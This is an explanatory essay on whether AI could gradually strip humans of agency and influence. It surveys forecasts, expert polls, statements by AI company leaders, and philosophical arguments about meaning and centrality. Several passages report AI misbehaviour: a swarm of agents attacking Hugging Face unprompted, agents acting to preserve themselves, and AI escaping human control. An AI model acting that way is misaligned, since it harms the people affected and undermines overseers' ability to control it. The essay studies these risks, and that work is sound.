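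Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into work that machines don't yet do, and they expect more and more of that work to consist of controlling AI.

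They restated the case in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which keeps the forecast of slow change in the labour market but separates it from the risk of misuse, because a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's computers without first reorganising a company. They recommend strengthening society's defences against misuse, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA, and oppose broad restrictions on which models companies may release. They admit that this approach needs competent ordinary policymaking, and that the American federal government is not very good at it. That is also a problem for anyone who relies on the same government to adjust its taxes and institutions before AI reduces its citizens' influence.

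Slow adoption of AI doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which by definition doesn't need speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't prove that AI is like earlier technologies. Tractors took several decades to replace farm horses, which supports the objection. But slow adoption does give a society more time to adapt, and one that has 40 years to change its tax system and constitution is much safer than one that has five.

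Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their forecast to a world where AI is far more advanced than today's but not superintelligent. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they say they don't know what will come after the period they forecast. Much of their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about whether machines will ever do nearly all the work, including controlling other machines. People will keep the influence that comes from being needed if machines never do, but if they do, human supervisors may be a temporary stage, as human partners were in chess.

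### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the hypothesis leaves out how societies react. He mainly disputes the inference that if people lose influence in one area, such losses will reinforce one another until they can't be reversed. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process, as when job losses lead to protests that lead to new laws. He also disputes the assumption that AI would spread in much the same way everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

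He denies that people would do nothing while they lost influence. But he doesn't show that institutions would go on serving people they no longer needed, or that AI can't replace most workers, so his criticism is compatible with the premise that people have influence because they are needed.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He also cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which he thinks may make them better at organising. He expects them to come into conflict with people who side with AI because they work for the companies that build it or have grown attached to a chatbot. He uses the term "social singularity" for a scenario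 in which the expectation of powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development before powerful AI arrives.

These examples also show the limits of resistance. The Luddites lost, and the power loom spread. The writers won protections in 2023, when the studios still needed their scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as well, a strike would cost the studios little. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, but at that point AI has done little harm, so fewer people see a reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues may be right that AI-run security forces could defeat a late revolt, and Jedlička may still be right that an earlier revolt would prevent that situation.

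Jedlička grants that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it. He also says a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Because his account allows almost any future, it is hard to refute. It still undermines the claim that disempowerment is the default result of present trends, but it gives no way to estimate how likely that result is.

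### Humanity's influence and most people's influence

Humanity as a whole could keep all of its influence while nearly all individuals lost theirs. If ten people owned every AI system and the systems obeyed them perfectly, humans would still direct the world. Life for the other eight billion might be much the same as if AI had taken over, although they could still appeal to the human owners.

Several writers consider this kind of concentration more likely than a loss of control to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than* sets out an argument that if AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get rich by working hard or having a good idea. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate, so each person's share of total wealth stays where it was when the change happened. *Capital in the 22nd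 Century* predicts that the gap will widen, because the very rich can buy into some of the most valuable private AI companies and ordinary savers can't. It concludes that preventing extreme inequality would essentially require a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital or the income from it. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to attract foreign investment and know-how that make their workers more productive.

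Fixed shares contradict Millidge's prediction that the original owners' share will dwindle. The result depends on who owns the AI systems that start the new businesses. Existing companies and investors will probably keep their share if they own these systems. If newcomers own them, power will pass from some people to others, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Humans will lose power to AI only if the systems own themselves or their owners can't control them.

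Even extreme concentration of wealth need not leave anyone poor. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times in terms of what it could buy for people, donating 1% of it would give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Everyone else would then be comfortable, but their comfort would depend on the billionaires' continued generosity.

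One kind of loss could also lead to the other. A small group might use AI to take power from everyone else and then become so dependent on its AI managers that it could no longer dismiss them. But a remedy for one kind can make the other worse. Putting the most powerful systems under a few trusted people would reduce the competition that pushes everyone to replace humans, but it would give those people enormous power. Spreading the systems widely would have the opposite effects.

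### What would count as evidence?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, the number of large companies that AI systems effectively run, how much popular culture AI produces, and whether laws become too complex for people to understand. These indicators would show whether institutions need people less, but not the disputed step of whether people lose influence as a result.

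Public budgets would be a better test. If the hypothesis is right, governments that replace wage taxes with revenue from AI should gradually spend a smaller share of their revenue on people who are neither rich nor economically useful, even when most voters want them to spend more. The hypothesis would be heavily undermined if several countries came to depend on AI revenue and still raised benefits, or taxed AI companies more, when voters asked. These countries would need to be democracies where most people had stopped working. Norway has kept generous benefits while earning large oil revenues, but most Norwegians of working age have jobs.

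Another indicator is how many people a government needs in order to use force. A government that needs 100,000 police officers to control a capital city is more vulnerable to disloyalty than one that needs 200 technicians. If governments obeyed laws that kept people in charge of weapons and arrests, even during a crisis, that would suggest that societies can deliberately protect their influence. So would cases in which a hospital, court or ministry found that an AI system served people badly and put humans back in charge despite the expense.

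The clearest evidence that people had lost influence without a takeover would be a government that ignored a large majority for years and suffered no consequences because it needed nothing from them, but by then it would probably be too late to use the evidence. Rising living standards would be very weak evidence either way, because under this hypothesis people could become richer for decades while losing control. A lack of protest would also be weak evidence, because people could be either content or hopeless.

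## Why do prominent people disagree about human agency?

Prominent people disagree about human agency partly because they forecast AI differently and partly because they mean different things by the term. Some are talking about who will make decisions, and others about whether life will still feel worthwhile. No democracy has yet stopped needing its citizens' work, so anyone who wants to prepare for that possibility has to rely on forecasts. Researchers have collected hundreds of forecasts from experts, who are divided, and the best-known people in the field have published their own.

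### What experts told Pew and Elon University

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether the design of AI systems would, by 2035, let people easily control most of the decisions about their lives that technology helps to make. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports that 56% of the 540 participants said no and 44% said yes.

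One respondent pointed out in a blog post, also called *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), that the question can be read in several ways. It could mean that some technology will give people control, or that most technology will. The respondent expected such technology to exist but doubted that people would use it. Others may have answered no because they thought people could keep control, but not easily.

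The experts also disagreed about whether people use the controls they have. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology policy institute, said people would be able to override most automated decisions, and that a company could not sell a system that failed to improve people's lives. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, said people can also override a search engine's default settings, but mostly don't. Atkinson's market argument works best when the buyer is also the person affected. A borrower, for example, has no say in which software a bank buys to turn down loan applicants.

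In 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how AI would change twelve human traits by 2035. *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) reports that 44% of the 301 respondents expected mostly negative change in people's agency, and 29% expected mostly positive change. For decision-making, 40% expected mostly positive change and 30% mostly negative. So at least 11% expected people's decision-making to improve without expecting the same of their agency. The two views are consistent, because a patient who follows excellent advice from a chatbot may make better decisions while deciding less for herself.

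American adults were more pessimistic about both agency and decision-making. In a national survey that July, Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) found that 49% expected mostly negative change in agency and 11% expected mostly positive change. For decision-making, the figures were 48% and 16%.

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the latest round of expert responses, collected between December 2025 and February 2026. Of the experts, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years, and 56% thought that AI that advanced would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. In their written answers, the experts worried most about the loss of agency. But the question grouped influence with control. It counted both a weather forecast that influences a farmer's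 decision to harvest and an automatic refusal that settles a loan application. The 2022 figure was also 56%, but the match is a coincidence because the two questions were different.

Neither organisation claims that its respondents represent experts in general. The centre invited more than 4,000 people in the latest round, and 386 replied. If half of those invited had been worried, and they had been twice as likely to reply as the rest, two-thirds of the replies would have come from worried people. The surveys are therefore more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of opinion.

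Many of the experts also predicted that most people would passively accept AI's influence. There is slight evidence of this in a public survey. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of American adults expected AI to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking, yet those who used AI daily said they were satisfied with how useful it was.

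### What Altman expects people to keep

Altman has been more confident that people will find meaning than that they will keep power. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that AI would give people more capability and agency, but warned that a good outcome was "not guaranteed". He described two possible futures, which *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI* quotes more fully. In one, "a small handful of companies" hold power by controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In the other, which he thought much better, power is spread among people.

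He had been more definite about meaning six months earlier, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he put "almost no probability mass" on a world where nobody has any meaning because AI does everything (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He expected people to find new games to play and new ways to be useful to each other, much as he expects them to go on feeling like main characters. But he thought there was a significant probability that the social contract would have to change. He also said that an AI system would clearly someday be able to run OpenAI much better than he could, and that he wanted OpenAI to be the first big company with an AI chief executive.

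In a 2023 Atlantic profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Altman said that as a younger adult he had feared that AI would far surpass people and colonise the universe, and that "humans were going to be left to the solar system". When the interviewer asked whether he meant as a nature reserve, he said "Exactly", but added that the idea now struck him as naive. Animals in a nature reserve have some moral standing, because their keepers protect them, but they don't decide how the reserve is run. Altman's later optimism about games and meaning is compatible with humans living that way, although the decentralised power he supports would prevent it if achieved.

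### Amodei and the calls to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put more emphasis on the danger of losing control, but he doesn't think people are helpless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, including whether developers hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

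Two months earlier, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had reversed his position and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, explains that he had considered the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying whether they would pursue the aims their developers intended had seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

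He changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He feared that more capable agents with the same fault could do far more damage.

Amodei's views had already been shifting. In January he wrote that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi complained that the same essay accepted the race to build it. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By September he wanted governments to speed up and also wanted AI companies to slow down.

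The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan to slow development without stopping it. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports that he hoped this would give "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

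Altman agreed the same day that companies "need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. That summer he had said he worried about AI escaping human control, but also about frightened people who wanted to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a reference to Amodei. Altman's two statements are compatible, though his emphasis had changed. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and reshared his own 2023 warning, implying that events had confirmed his opinion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

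Other people wanted to go further, or not to slow down at all. Links' *The silent bomb*, an essay from the anti-capitalist left, describes a petition in which about 1,400 engineers at AI companies asked for ways to regulate the pace of development. It also cites an international statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. The essay reports that President Trump called the warnings a "hoax".

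The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about whether AI systems will do as they are told. It is much weaker evidence about how soon AI systems could do most work, or whether people would keep any influence if those systems obeyed.

### How capable, and how soon?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. It counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

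Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. *AI 2027* (2025), which he co-wrote, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. He and his co-authors presented the scenario as plausible and said it might well take longer.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since a company could automate AI research before any AI system could replace the best lawyers and teachers. Most of the rest comes from how far each side trusts current trends to continue. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated that the length of task AI can manage was doubling every four to four and a half months. In May 2026, METR considered its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so starting from 16 hours, agents would manage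 year-long tasks after about seven doublings, around the end of 2028. If each doubling took seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, they would reach that point in 2030.

Neither date is close to 2050. Someone who expects AGI that late must therefore believe that the trend will slow down, or that completing a long test task is much easier than doing a job. The second belief has some support, because agents do worse on OpenAI's own research tasks than you would expect from METR's tests. But the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

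Forecasts of this kind have also been unstable. According to The Atlantic's profile of Altman, the median forecast for AGI's arrival on the prediction site Metaculus moved from about 2050 to about 2026 in three and a half years. In July 2026, the site's forecasters expected a weak form of AGI in 2028 and a stronger one in 2032.

Timing matters for human agency because it determines how long people have to adapt. People who think the change will take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology*, can reasonably expect ordinary politics to deal with much of it, but people who think it will happen in three years can't.

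### Will the systems do as they are told?

Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. LeCun and Bengio now disagree about whether people could direct machines more intelligent than themselves.

LeCun thinks engineers can build AI systems with fixed objectives and guardrails, so that they do what people ask within set limits. He compares people using such systems to managers whose staff are smarter than they are. Bengio thinks nobody yet knows how to give a powerful agent goals that it will reliably keep to, and fears that such agents would act to preserve themselves. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without having goals of its own.

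The attack on Hugging Face supports Bengio's view of present systems. LeCun could reply that those agents ran on language models, which he considers a dead end and wants to replace with a different design. That would be a fair reply, but nobody can test it until someone builds a comparably capable system of that design. Bengio's plan also has a weakness, because customers want agents that do things. A company could add software that acts on his careful predictor's predictions, or buy agents from someone else.

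Some people think only governments can solve this problem. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026) argues that humanity's survival, if it is possible, probably depends on an international agreement to restrict AI that can outthink people until researchers can make it reliable. If LeCun is right that engineers can build obedience into AI, such an agreement is unnecessary.

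### Can people keep deciding what is worth doing?

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have written that they do not want a future in which everything is entirely automated. On this view, people could hand over nearly all of the work and still be in charge of it.

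One OpenAI employee doubts that this will happen by default. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) says his team's purpose there is to work out how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency. In *The Silent Consensus*, a November 2026 essay that gives his own views, he warns, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that competition could push companies to hand over their decisions to AI. If this happened across the economy, people would give up what he calls their primacy, even if every AI system was obedient.

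Ball uses "primacy" to mean that humans collectively are the Earth's main actors. He distinguishes this from control, because nobody controls the whole world now. He thinks many people believe, but seldom say, that humans will inevitably lose their primacy, or at least that any other future is hard to imagine. He calls this belief the "silent consensus." He rejects it but admits that he finds it hard to describe how humans would keep their primacy alongside vastly superhuman machines.

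Altman's hope for an AI chief executive shows how hard it is to separate work from decisions, since much of a chief executive's job is deciding what is worth doing. If an AI system ran OpenAI, people would keep the role the company promises them only if a human board or someone else set the system's aims, understood its results and could dismiss it.

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called for "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that is extremely capable at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, but has limited autonomy and always serves people. A hospital could use such a system for superhuman diagnosis without letting it run the hospital. But if Ball is right about competition, a company that limits its AI's autonomy may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suleyman's proposal would probably work best where regulators can impose the same limits on everyone, as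 they already do with medical devices.

### Who will own the systems?

Altman told Cowen that the most likely way for AI to make the world much better was for OpenAI to "put a really great superintelligence in the hands of everybody" at a very low price. People would work out for themselves what to do with it. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* likewise describes building customisable tools as a way to put power into people's hands.

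The historian Jill Lepore thinks power is moving the other way. Her 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, describes a form of government in which corporations make the machines that rule people. In *Rule by automation*, a review of the book, Szalai explains that Lepore traces the artificial state to a "perfectly sensible" wish to make government more efficient. Governments began by counting people in a census, then gave them identification numbers. In Lepore's account, people now have to accept the authority of machines because only machines can make sense of so much data, much as subjects once had to accept the divine right of kings.

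Altman and Lepore are partly describing different aspects of the same product. A woman who starts a business with ChatGPT's help gains real agency, because she can do things she couldn't do before. But she doesn't own the system, and OpenAI can change how it behaves, raise the price or withdraw it. Cheap access spreads the use of AI much more widely than control over it. Altman's picture is closer to the truth if she can easily switch to a competitor or run a good model on her own computer, while Lepore's is closer if a few companies own every good model.

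Cornell researcher J. Nathan Matias told Pew that in 2035, as in 2022, the question would be "which humans are in control" and whether anyone would hold them accountable.

### Disagreements about what "central" means

The historian Yuval Noah Harari sounds like Altman's opposite. In *Nexus* (2024), he argues that AI differs from earlier inventions because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself, which makes it an agent rather than a tool. A printing press could copy a book but could not write one or choose which book to print. He fears that people will increasingly live under computer decisions they can't understand.

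Harari and Altman could both turn out to be right, because Harari is talking about human agency, while Altman's most confident predictions are about meaning and people's place at the centre of their own stories. Altman largely accepts Harari's premise, since he expects an AI system to make better decisions than he does at his own company. Harari has long argued that people hold their societies together with invented stories, so he would hardly be surprised if they kept telling stories with themselves at the centre.

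Hinton and Ball have a real disagreement. At a conference in August 2025, Hinton suggested that developers try to give AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became much more intelligent than they are. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but it can't choose where the family lives. Hinton's proposal would secure people's moral standing but leave them little agency.

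Ball describes a similar outcome, in which kind machines run the world for people's benefit, as the "happy version" of the future he rejects. People would be passengers in a very nice car, with no control over where it went. He and Hinton could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether to welcome the result. The computer scientist Richard Sutton would give a third answer, since he is willing to see AI succeed humanity.

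### What the speakers stand to gain

Altman runs a company that sells AI, and people are less likely to demand restrictions on AI if they expect to remain the central actors. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a pro-technology newsletter, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer".

Warnings about AI can also be good for business. A chief executive who says that AI will soon be immensely powerful is also advertising his product, and safety rules may burden small competitors more than large ones. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the charge that Amodei is protecting his market position and thinks he feels a genuine obligation to describe what is coming. Outlook India notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.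 That could have made the call more attractive, as a way of looking responsible, or riskier, since investors usually want growth.

The critics have interests as well. LeCun left Meta to start a company that would benefit if investors lost faith in language models. Safety organisations raise money from people who are afraid of AI. Lepore and Harari sell books, and a professor who has spent years predicting slow progress would be embarrassed to be wrong.

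None of this refutes what they say. Anyone can check the argument that competition pushes companies to take risks they would prefer to avoid, whatever the motives of the person making it. Amodei, who runs one of those companies, and Links, which blames capitalist ownership for the whole problem, both make a version of this argument. Their interests are so opposed that they are unlikely to have invented it for the same selfish reason.

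Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word for something, such as what a company found when it tested an unreleased model. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by Brittney Ball). He and Altman have promised to let evaluators in, and those evaluators could check these choices if the companies also let them publish what they find.

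## Does it matter whether humans remain central?

It matters a great deal whether people keep some power to direct their own lives, and much less whether they remain the most capable or important beings. Philosophers argued about worlds run by kind machines, like the one Ball rejects, long before anyone tried to build one.

### Would it be enough to feel central?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A woman who wanted to write a great novel would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she was writing one and unaware of the tank. Nozick expected people to refuse, because he thought we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the woman in the tank would do nothing and be nobody in particular.

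If Nozick is right, people could go on feeling like the main characters, as Altman predicts, and still have lost something important. But Altman's future differs from Nozick's experience machine because people would know that AI did the work, and their friends and children would be real. The comparison fits someone who is mistaken about her own part, such as a manager who thinks she steers a company that would do exactly the same without her.

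Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result a person would have produced. This is closer to what AI companies offer, because a novel it produced would exist and other people could read it. He still found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us".

Later experiments cast doubt on what the usual reaction to the tank shows. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked small groups of students to imagine that an official had come to the door, told them they had been put in the tank by mistake, and offered to return them to their real lives. 46% chose to stay when they were told nothing about those lives, and half chose to stay when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people who refuse to enter the tank may be attached to the life they have,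 whether or not it is real.

His results fit poorly with both the view that people care only about pleasant experiences and the view that they care above all about reality. If the first were true, most of the participants told they were really millionaires in Monaco should have chosen to leave the machine, and if the second were true, nearly everyone should have. Dan Weijers tried to remove the effect of attachment to a familiar life by asking people to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine. Opinion was fairly evenly divided, whereas most people had refused to enter the machine themselves. Nozick's example therefore gives weaker support than he thought to the view that reality matters to everyone. Attachment to a familiar life isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since someone may stay because she loves the people she knows.

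The experiments also suggest that people's contentment with a future run by AI would be poor evidence that it is good. People who grew up in that future would probably be attached to it and might not want to leave, just as people today don't want to enter the tank.

People can feel central without being under an illusion. A father who teaches his daughter to swim is central to an event that matters to both of them, and he can be proud of it without supposing that it matters to the galaxy. The size of the universe doesn't make his achievement worth any less. As Kahane (2013) argues in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, a pain is just as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one, and the same is true of other things that are good or bad in themselves. But the father's pride is justified because he did the teaching. If an AI tutor had taught her while he watched, he could be pleased that she can swim,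 but he would have less to be proud of.

### From people who act to people who are served

John Danaher, a legal philosopher at Galway, argues in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* that automation could leave people well looked after but with little to do that matters. He distinguishes moral agents, who can act and take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, who can be harmed or benefited and to whom others have duties. Most adults are both, but a newborn is only a patient.

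Danaher's argument does not require hostile or superintelligent machines. In the film *WALL-E*, robots that seem to care about their human passengers carry them around a spaceship on motorised chairs and bring them food and entertainment. Danaher regards this as satire but thinks the mechanism is plausible. He treats agency as something like a muscle that people keep but that weakens if they don't use it.

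Losing one outlet for agency need not matter if others stay open. A self-driving car without a steering wheel replaces the driver instead of extending what the driver can do, but it also frees the driver's time for something else. The danger is that the other outlets close too. Work is one of the main ways people help others and support their families. Someone who lost her job could turn to politics, but officials increasingly follow recommendations they can't understand or challenge. She could turn to her private life, but apps already choose people's dates and tell them when to exercise. Danaher accepts that a basic income would replace her wages, but says it would also make her more of a patient, because she would receive the money without producing anything for it.

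He thinks this would undermine liberal democracy as well as individual lives. Liberal states give citizens rights to liberty because they regard citizens as capable of running their own lives. If people rarely did so, those rights would come to seem less important.

Chan replies in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher needs to support two assumptions: that AI will be friendly enough not to destroy people, and that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on it for motivation and decisions. The second assumption is more doubtful. Millions of people run for pleasure although they own cars, and chess players still choose their own moves. But people who supervise AI agents tend to stop paying attention. People seem to resist the temptation when they enjoy the activity and give in when it bores them, so they may give in on politics, much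 of which is boring.

### A life of games

Danaher doesn't think the solution is to save jobs. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019), a later defence of games, argues that work is bad for most workers even though many enjoy it. Each person gains by taking a job, he says, but when everyone does, the resulting system gives employers too much power over workers, makes employment insecure and takes over people's time and thoughts. He also thinks technology is making this worse.

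Machines that could do everyone's job could also do science and help the poor, so people would lose some of the most meaningful activities along with the dull ones. Danaher once hoped people could keep up by merging with technology, but he came to think this was a gamble that might only draw people back into work if it succeeded. He now recommends leaving tasks like science and helping the poor to the machines and spending more time on games, family and friends.

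Danaher takes his definition of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits. The most efficient way for a golfer to get a ball into a hole would be to carry it there, but she accepts rules that require clubs because otherwise she could not play golf. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, in the sense that winning it serves no higher purpose. The skills and friendships players gain are still real. He compares players to craftspeople, who want to do something well for its own sake but are often distracted by the need to make money.

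The comparison with craft supports his argument less than it seems to. A good carpenter cares about how she works, but she also cares whether the chair will hold someone's weight, and part of her satisfaction comes from knowing that someone will sit in it. In a life of trivial activities, she wouldn't have to sell chairs, but nobody would need them either. In Farsight's *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty makes a related objection, that work holds communities together. Clubs and teams do this too, though people can leave a club more easily than a job.

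Suits foresaw a different problem, which is that people who are free to play games all day might still need to believe that someone needs what they make. At the end of *The Grasshopper* (1978), his hero imagines a utopia where people have nothing to do but play games. Some of them can't bear to think that their lives are only games, so they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and eventually they ban the computers.

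In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) still lists the risk that people will become patients among five threats from automation, and he proposes virtual worlds as a way to preserve agency. These would differ from Nozick's experience machine because people would know where they were, make real choices and meet real people. But a player's agency would extend only as far as the game, and someone else would decide whether to keep the servers running. A life of games could be a good one, but people would still need some say over the institutions that made it possible.

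### When even chosen effort is unnecessary

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. People would then lack practical reasons to make an effort even in their free time, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow", because they still had problems such as scarcity and sickness and only handled them better.

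In what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, people have no jobs but still have plenty to do for themselves. A retired woman may swim to stay healthy and study Italian to talk to her neighbours. In deep redundancy, tiny machines in her body could keep her fit without swimming, and a change to her brain could give her Italian overnight. She could also have herself altered to enjoy doing nothing, since human nature would become "entirely malleable", according to the book's description reproduced in *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today*.

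Games would partly survive, because someone who had a machine hit the golf ball for her would not have played. But someone who plays for exercise or pleasure could get either without golf. Only people who valued playing for its own sake would still have a reason to play, and they could remove that desire whenever they liked.

Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists several sources of purpose that Bostrom considers, including tradition, enchantment and making the universe more interesting. The most promising is a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs something from one particular person. If a bride asks her brother to speak at her wedding, a machine could write and deliver a better speech, but it would not be her brother. Her request gives him a real reason to make an effort and makes him central to the wedding, though this is a more modest ambition than being central to history. People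 could give one another such reasons indefinitely.

The writer Calum Chace finds the premise implausible, because every problem people have solved has revealed new ones. He prefers to imagine a very good world that gets slightly better each day. He may well be right, but new problems would give people a purpose only if machines couldn't solve those too. Arena Magazine makes the more basic objection that Bostrom asks how humans would fare in this world but never how anything else would. Other kinds of mind might do very well there, and their interests might count as much as ours.

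### What else of value exists?

Kahane argues that how much humanity matters depends on what else has value. He distinguishes a thing's value from its significance, which is how much attention it deserves once everything else is considered. A stain on a suit is a small misfortune, for example, but it deserves no attention from someone who has just witnessed a terrible accident, even though the stain is just as bad as before.

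The vastness of space could make humanity insignificant only if space were full of things that mattered. As far as anyone knows, it is almost empty of them. An exploding star has no feelings, so its size is no reason to care about it unless it harms or helps someone who does. Kahane argues that if Earth has the only life in the universe, humans and other animals may be the only things that matter, and humans probably matter most. If the universe contains many civilisations, humanity is only one of them. Nobody knows which is true, so nobody can say yet whether humanity is cosmically important.

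Being at the centre in this sense would be nothing to boast about, because people would be there only for lack of competitors and would have no one to admire them for it. Kahane thinks it would be a responsibility, since human extinction might end everything of value. He adds that billions of other people already make each of us insignificant by this standard, which most of us have learned to live with.

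Kahane was not writing about AI, but his distinction implies that only conscious machines could reduce humanity's importance. Machines that did all the work but felt nothing would leave people as important as before, in his sense, because the machines would matter only through their effects on beings with interests. If there were 99 conscious machines for every person, and each mattered as much as a person does, humanity would make up 1% of what mattered. Each person's pain would still be as bad as it is now. Similarly, workers' share of income in Restrepo's economy could fall almost to nothing without a cut in their total pay.

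This should reassure people who fear that conscious AI would make their lives worthless, but it is less reassuring for anyone who thinks humanity has a right to come first. Kahane says it matters that beings like us exist, but not especially that they are human.

### Is it a prejudice to side with humans?

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought people could side with humanity without showing that it has cosmic importance. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003, he argued that there is no test of cosmic importance for humanity to pass or fail, so people have to judge what matters from a human point of view.

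Critics call it speciesism to give humans priority just because they are human, and compare it to racism. Peter Singer made the term famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that equal suffering deserves equal consideration, whatever the species. The term has since spread to arguments about AI. Elon Musk has said that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for worrying about what machines might do to people.

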